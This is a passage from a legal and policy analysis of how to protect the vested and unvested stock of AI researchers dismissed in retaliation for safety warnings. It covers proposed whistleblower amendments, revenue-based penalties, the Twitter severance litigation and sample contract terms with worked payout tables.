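There is a reasonable case for doubling the award for lost stock, because R might not win. If R has a 50% chance of winning $18.2 million, the claim is worth on average what R lost. But doubling ties the punishment to the share price instead of the company's conduct, so a company whose stock has tripled would pay far more for the same dismissal than one whose stock has stayed flat. It would be better to count stock once, double the wages, and rely on a civil penalty for further deterrence. If Congress won't enact a serious penalty, doubling the stock award is a crude but useful substitute.

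A short provision could settle most of these points:

> Relief shall include all equity that the covered individual would have received or kept but for the violation, whether or not it had vested. The employer shall deliver the equity itself or, if it cannot, pay the value each award had on the first date the individual could have sold it.

The award would underpay someone who would have held their shares through a boom, but both sides could calculate it from company records and public prices.

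Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding one more sentence that expressly defines clawing back equity as a form of retaliation. This would help R if the company cancelled the vested options. AWPA already forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so R has a decent argument without the sentence, but the company could dispute it.

The sentence would not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, because the company did not impose its exit terms in response to a report. Gitau and colleagues propose a separate amendment for this problem, modelled on an SEC rule. It would ban agreements that could discourage protected reports, even if nobody has yet tried to make one. Their draft lists confidentiality, non-disclosure, non-disparagement and "similar" agreements. It should also name terms that require employees to sign such an agreement to keep their vested stock.

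### Acceleration, injunctions and a revenue-based penalty

Gitau and colleagues also recommend accelerated vesting as a form of front pay, so that unvested stock would vest as soon as the employee wins. They give the idea one sentence and no draft text. They expect it to encourage reports much as the SEC's reward programme does, but the comparison is weak. The SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful case, whereas acceleration would pay only people who had suffered retaliation, however useful their report was.

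Acceleration is more useful for avoiding guesswork about how long an employee would have stayed. The colleague with 50,000 RSUs left to vest after judgment would receive $4.15 million of stock immediately. R would gain nothing from acceleration if judgment came after two years, because every vesting date would have passed.

For interim relief, Gitau and colleagues would copy section 98.7 of California's Labor Code, which lets the Labor Commissioner ask a court for a temporary order after finding reasonable cause. In a federal law, the Labor Department would presumably take the Commissioner's place. The Department might not act before R's first RSUs lapse, three months after the dismissal. Congress would do better to copy section 1107.1, which lets the employee go to court directly.

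They also cite the federal Mine Act as a precedent, and its test is easier to meet than reasonable cause. If the Labor Department finds that a miner's retaliation complaint is not frivolous, the commission that hears mine safety cases must order temporary reinstatement.

The largest change would be a civil penalty of up to 1% of the company's worldwide revenue in the previous year for each violation. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, so its maximum would have been about $130 million. If a company that retaliates has only a 5% chance of having to pay, an award of $9.9 million plus the maximum penalty gives an expected cost of about $7.0 million, roughly what the company saves by cancelling R's RSUs. Doubling the RSUs would add only about $0.4 million to the expected cost. If the Labor Secretary imposed a tenth of the maximum penalty, the expected cost would fall to about $1.1 million.

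The draft gives the Secretary no minimum penalty and no criteria for choosing the amount. The penalty would also be very small for a young AI company that has raised billions from investors but has almost no revenue. Basing it on the higher of revenue and annual spending would avoid that problem.

The procedure may also be open to a constitutional challenge because the Secretary would impose the penalty after an administrative hearing. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties. An employer would argue that the same applies to retaliation. The drafters could avoid this argument by having the department sue in federal court.

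Individuals would face a civil penalty of at most $10,000, but the proposed amendments would also make managers criminally liable if they authorise or knowingly take part in retaliation. The maximum sentence would be one year in prison, or five if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger, as R did. Prosecutors would have to prove intent to retaliate, and Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions. Even so, criminal liability is the only one of their proposals that would give R's manager much to lose personally.

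### Terms that executives already have

Companies can protect unvested stock by contract without waiting for Congress, and many already do so for senior executives. An executive who expects a new owner to dismiss them might resist a takeover that would be good for shareholders. Companies therefore often promise that the executive's stock will vest if a new owner takes control and then dismisses them without cause.

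Twitter's 2013 *Change of Control Severance Policy* protected the unvested stock of executives dismissed in the twelve months after a takeover. A percentage of that stock, set in each executive's individual agreement, vested immediately, and the company delivered shares due under restricted stock units (RSUs) on the 61st day after the dismissal. A buyer had to take on these obligations and could not reduce the benefits during those twelve months without the executive's consent.

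The same reasoning applies to R. A company that wants honest warnings about its models should not let people lose millions for giving them. The terms also show that accelerated vesting is practical. But a takeover is a public event that an employee cannot invent, whereas R and the company will disagree about whether there was any retaliation. Even a public takeover did not protect Twitter's executives from a dispute about whether they were dismissed for cause.

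### The Twitter severance suit

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on October 27, 2022, and dismissed the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, and three other senior officers the same day. Two later versions of Twitter's severance policy promised them a year's salary plus their unvested stock at the takeover price, so there was no need to argue over a valuation date. Fortune (2024) put Agrawal's severance at roughly $50 million.

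The four sued in 2024. In its *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Fifth Cause of Action*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised their allegations, assuming for that ruling that they were true. About ten minutes after the chief legal officer released her signature to complete the merger, each of the four received a letter from Musk dismissing them for cause, with no facts to support it. An administrator Musk had appointed rejected their claims, alleging gross negligence and wilful misconduct. They appealed to a three-person committee that Musk had created and that included the same administrator. According to Mintz's *A Post (f/n/a “Tweet”) to Remind Plan Sponsors of Key Considerations* (2024), the committee also found gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but relied on different acts. The executives said they had no chance to answer the new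 accusations.

The 2013 policy defines cause fairly carefully, but a company could still use the files on R's laptop to get around the definition. Misusing confidential information counts only if it causes material harm, so copying the test results would probably not qualify. Breaking a written policy counts only after 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the breach, and R could use that time to delete the files. But the company could instead call the copying "willful misconduct", which requires neither harm nor notice. The policy also makes the administrator's decisions "conclusive and binding", so a narrow definition offers little protection if the company controls who applies it.

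Musk and the company also argued that the executives could receive the severance only by signing a general release, which would end their separate claim that he had dismissed them to avoid paying it. The judge did not decide this point. A clause protecting R's stock should state that R can accept the stock without giving up the retaliation claim.

The judge let the separate claim go ahead because someone who manages a benefit plan under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, may have to compensate plan members for a breach of duty. The executives had not adequately claimed front pay. They had not alleged that they would have stayed at the company, and Agrawal reportedly had a resignation letter ready. Ordinary stock plans usually fall outside ERISA, so R probably could not rely on its duties for plan managers and would need equivalent duties in the contract.

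The two sides told the court on September 30, 2025 that they had settled, almost three years after the dismissals. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Settles Suit by Ex-Twitter CEO Over Denied Severance Pay* (2025) put the claim at $128 million and reported that the terms were not public. Three other senior employees settled claims for more than $53 million the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, X Corp. Strike Deal in Another Twitter Severance Lawsuit* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the company agreed in August 2025 to settle a claim by lower-paid staff for $500 million in unpaid severance. All of these employees waited years, even though none of them had to prove retaliation for a warning.

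### What a contract can protect

The simplest protection is a ban on cancelling or buying back vested stock. It applies whenever someone leaves, so R would not have to prove the reason for the dismissal. The ban fails if the company can amend the plan without R's consent, or if there is an exception for "cause" and the company decides what counts as cause. The ban should also bind any company that buys the employer.

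A longer period to exercise vested options also applies automatically when the job ends. Some technology companies allow several years instead of 90 days. R would no longer need to find up to $3.3 million within 90 days, and a recent recruit would keep much of the option value that the shorter limit destroys. The longer period is useless if a for-cause clause cancels the options first. Holders of incentive stock options lose their favourable tax treatment if they exercise more than three months after leaving. On R's $8.0 million gain, that could add about $1.4 million to R's tax bill, still far less than the loss if the options expired.

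A contract can protect unvested stock by letting it continue to vest during a dispute. Once a dismissed researcher made a claim, their restricted stock units (RSUs) would keep vesting on the original schedule until the claim was decided. Most plans end vesting when "continuous service" ends, so the contract must count the dispute period as service. The risk for the company is that a former employee with a weak claim could collect stock for years.

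An independent trustee can reduce that danger by holding each instalment of shares until the case ends, then giving them to R after a win or returning them to the company after a loss. The arrangement can fail if the share price collapses while nobody is allowed to sell, so R should be able to tell the trustee to sell and hold the cash. It can also fail if the company goes bankrupt, because companies often use trusts whose assets their creditors can reach. They use these trusts because employees might otherwise owe tax before they receive anything.

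Acceleration after a finding of retaliation would give R the remaining stock at once, without requiring R to return to a hostile workplace. But an ordinary plan cancels unvested stock on the day of the dismissal, so there may be nothing left to accelerate when the finding comes two years later. The contract therefore has to keep the awards open until the claim ends. Findings are rare compared with settlements, so the clause would matter mostly as leverage in negotiations. Any settlement should state what happens to the stock.

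A clause guaranteeing equal access to tender offers would let former employees sell shares whenever current staff can. The clause has to guarantee the same price and the same maximum each person may sell, or the company could admit R to a sale and let R sell almost nothing. It cannot help if the company never holds another sale.

Finally, an independent arbitrator chosen by both sides should decide whether the company had cause for any dismissal that triggers a loss of stock. The company would have to prove the grounds stated in its dismissal letter and could not add new ones. The arbitrator may still favor the company if it pays them regularly and they want more work. AWPA would forbid forcing R to arbitrate the retaliation claim first, so the arbitrator should decide only what the stock plan requires.

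OpenAI publicly promised two of these protections after the 2024 dispute over its exit papers: no cancellation of vested units, and equal terms in tender offers. A company can withdraw a public promise more easily than a contract term, and neither promise protects unvested stock. AI companies rarely publish the stock agreements of ordinary staff, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many offer more protection.

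Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could help appoint an independent decision-maker. According to Anthropic's *S-1*, the trustees have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. The trust can generally elect a majority of the board. Its trustees are not experts in employment disputes, but they could choose a retired judge who is.

### When protection should begin

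A term may protect people with weak claims if it begins too early, or have nothing left to protect if it begins too late. The table uses R's eight quarterly instalments at a constant $83 and assumes each term protects only future vesting dates.

| What starts the protection | When it might happen | RSUs R has already missed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notice to the company | Month 1 | None | A weak claim can start it |
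| A court finds reasonable cause | Months 2–4 | Up to $1.04m | R has seen few internal messages |
| The Labor Department finds reasonable cause | Month 21, as in the Exxon case | $7.26m | Too late for most of the stock |
| Final judgment | Months 24–48 | $8.3m | Too late for all of it |

An employee should be able to give notice by sending the company a letter, which takes a day, rather than having to file a lawsuit. Devin Kim sued xAI about nine months after it dismissed him, Claims Journal reports. If his stock vested quarterly, about three instalments would have lapsed before a lawsuit could start the protection.

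The three kinds of trigger can also work together. After a letter, the stock would keep vesting but the trustee would hold it, so a false claim would cost the company little. If a court or arbitrator found reasonable cause, the trustee could release enough for R to live on and pay a lawyer. R would receive the rest only after winning. If R lost, the company would recover everything except the living costs, and it could limit that risk by capping those costs at R's former salary.

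### Objections from companies

Companies will worry that employees who expect to lose their jobs will file complaints strategically. If stock vested unconditionally during the dispute, someone with R's grant would gain $1.04 million for every quarter they could prolong it. If a trustee holds the stock until the dispute ends, they gain nothing unless they win. The contract should also require that the employee reasonably believed in the danger they reported, and the company can protect itself by recording performance problems when they arise instead of after a complaint. Some employees will still use the clause to get a better settlement, because a company may pay to have its stock back sooner.

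Acceleration can overpay a dismissed researcher. If R won after six months and took another job, R could receive all the old RSUs 18 months early while earning new stock elsewhere. A colleague with four years of unvested stock could gain much more. The clause can limit acceleration to stock due to vest within two years of the dismissal and deduct the value of any stock earned from a new employer in that period.

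The cost to shareholders is usually small, because the company has already granted the stock and expected to deliver it if R stayed. The extra cost is mainly the stock for R's replacement, which was $1–2 million over two years in the earlier example. Directors also have to consider the harm that could follow if employees stay silent about problems. Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most because the company is a public benefit corporation, so they must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

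Tax law is another obstacle, because Section 409A of the tax code restricts when companies can pay deferred compensation. If a plan breaks those rules, the employee owes an additional 20% tax plus interest. On $8.3 million of RSUs, that would be $1.66 million before interest. Under its policy, Twitter did not reimburse employees for such taxes. The rules allow some delay during a genuine dispute if the employee pursues payment promptly, so a tax lawyer can usually avoid this problem if the terms are drafted before the company grants the stock, but fixing it after a dismissal is much harder.

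### Sample terms and what they give R

These terms are a starting point for a lawyer, not finished contract language.

On vested stock:

> Vested stock belongs to you. The company may not cancel it or buy it back without your consent, no matter why your job ends. You may exercise vested options until the expiry date in the original grant.

On continued vesting:

> If you tell the company in writing within 30 days that your dismissal was retaliation, your unvested stock keeps its vesting dates for up to 24 months while you pursue the claim. An independent trustee holds each instalment and sells it if you ask. You receive the shares or the cash if you win, and the company receives them if you lose or drop the claim.

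On acceleration:

> You do not forfeit unvested awards while you pursue a retaliation claim. If a court, agency or arbitrator finds retaliation, all stock due to vest within 24 months of your dismissal vests on the day of the finding. Accepting the stock does not waive any claim.

On cause:

> The dismissal letter must state the company's grounds for cause, and the company may not add others later. An arbitrator chosen by both sides decides whether the company has proved those grounds. Copying information to support a protected report is not cause unless you gave it to someone not legally allowed to receive it.

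Suppose the company dismisses R for cause over the laptop and cancels all the stock, and a court then finds retaliation but awards only wages. The table shows how much of R's $16.3 million in stock the first three terms would save if the share price stayed constant.

| Term in R's contract | Claim fails | R wins in month 12 | R wins in month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Vested stock protected | $8.0m | $8.0m | $8.0m |
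| Continued vesting with a trustee | $0 | $4.15m | $8.3m |
| Acceleration after a finding | $0 | $8.3m | $8.3m |
| All three | $8.0m | $16.3m | $16.3m |

Only the protection for vested stock helps R after a failed claim, and it applies without a finding by anyone. A company willing to adopt just one term should adopt this one.

Continued vesting and acceleration give R the same amount in month 24 only because the table holds the share price constant. If the shares fell by $5 a quarter, R would receive $1.75 million more by having the trustee sell each instalment as it vested than by waiting for the finding.
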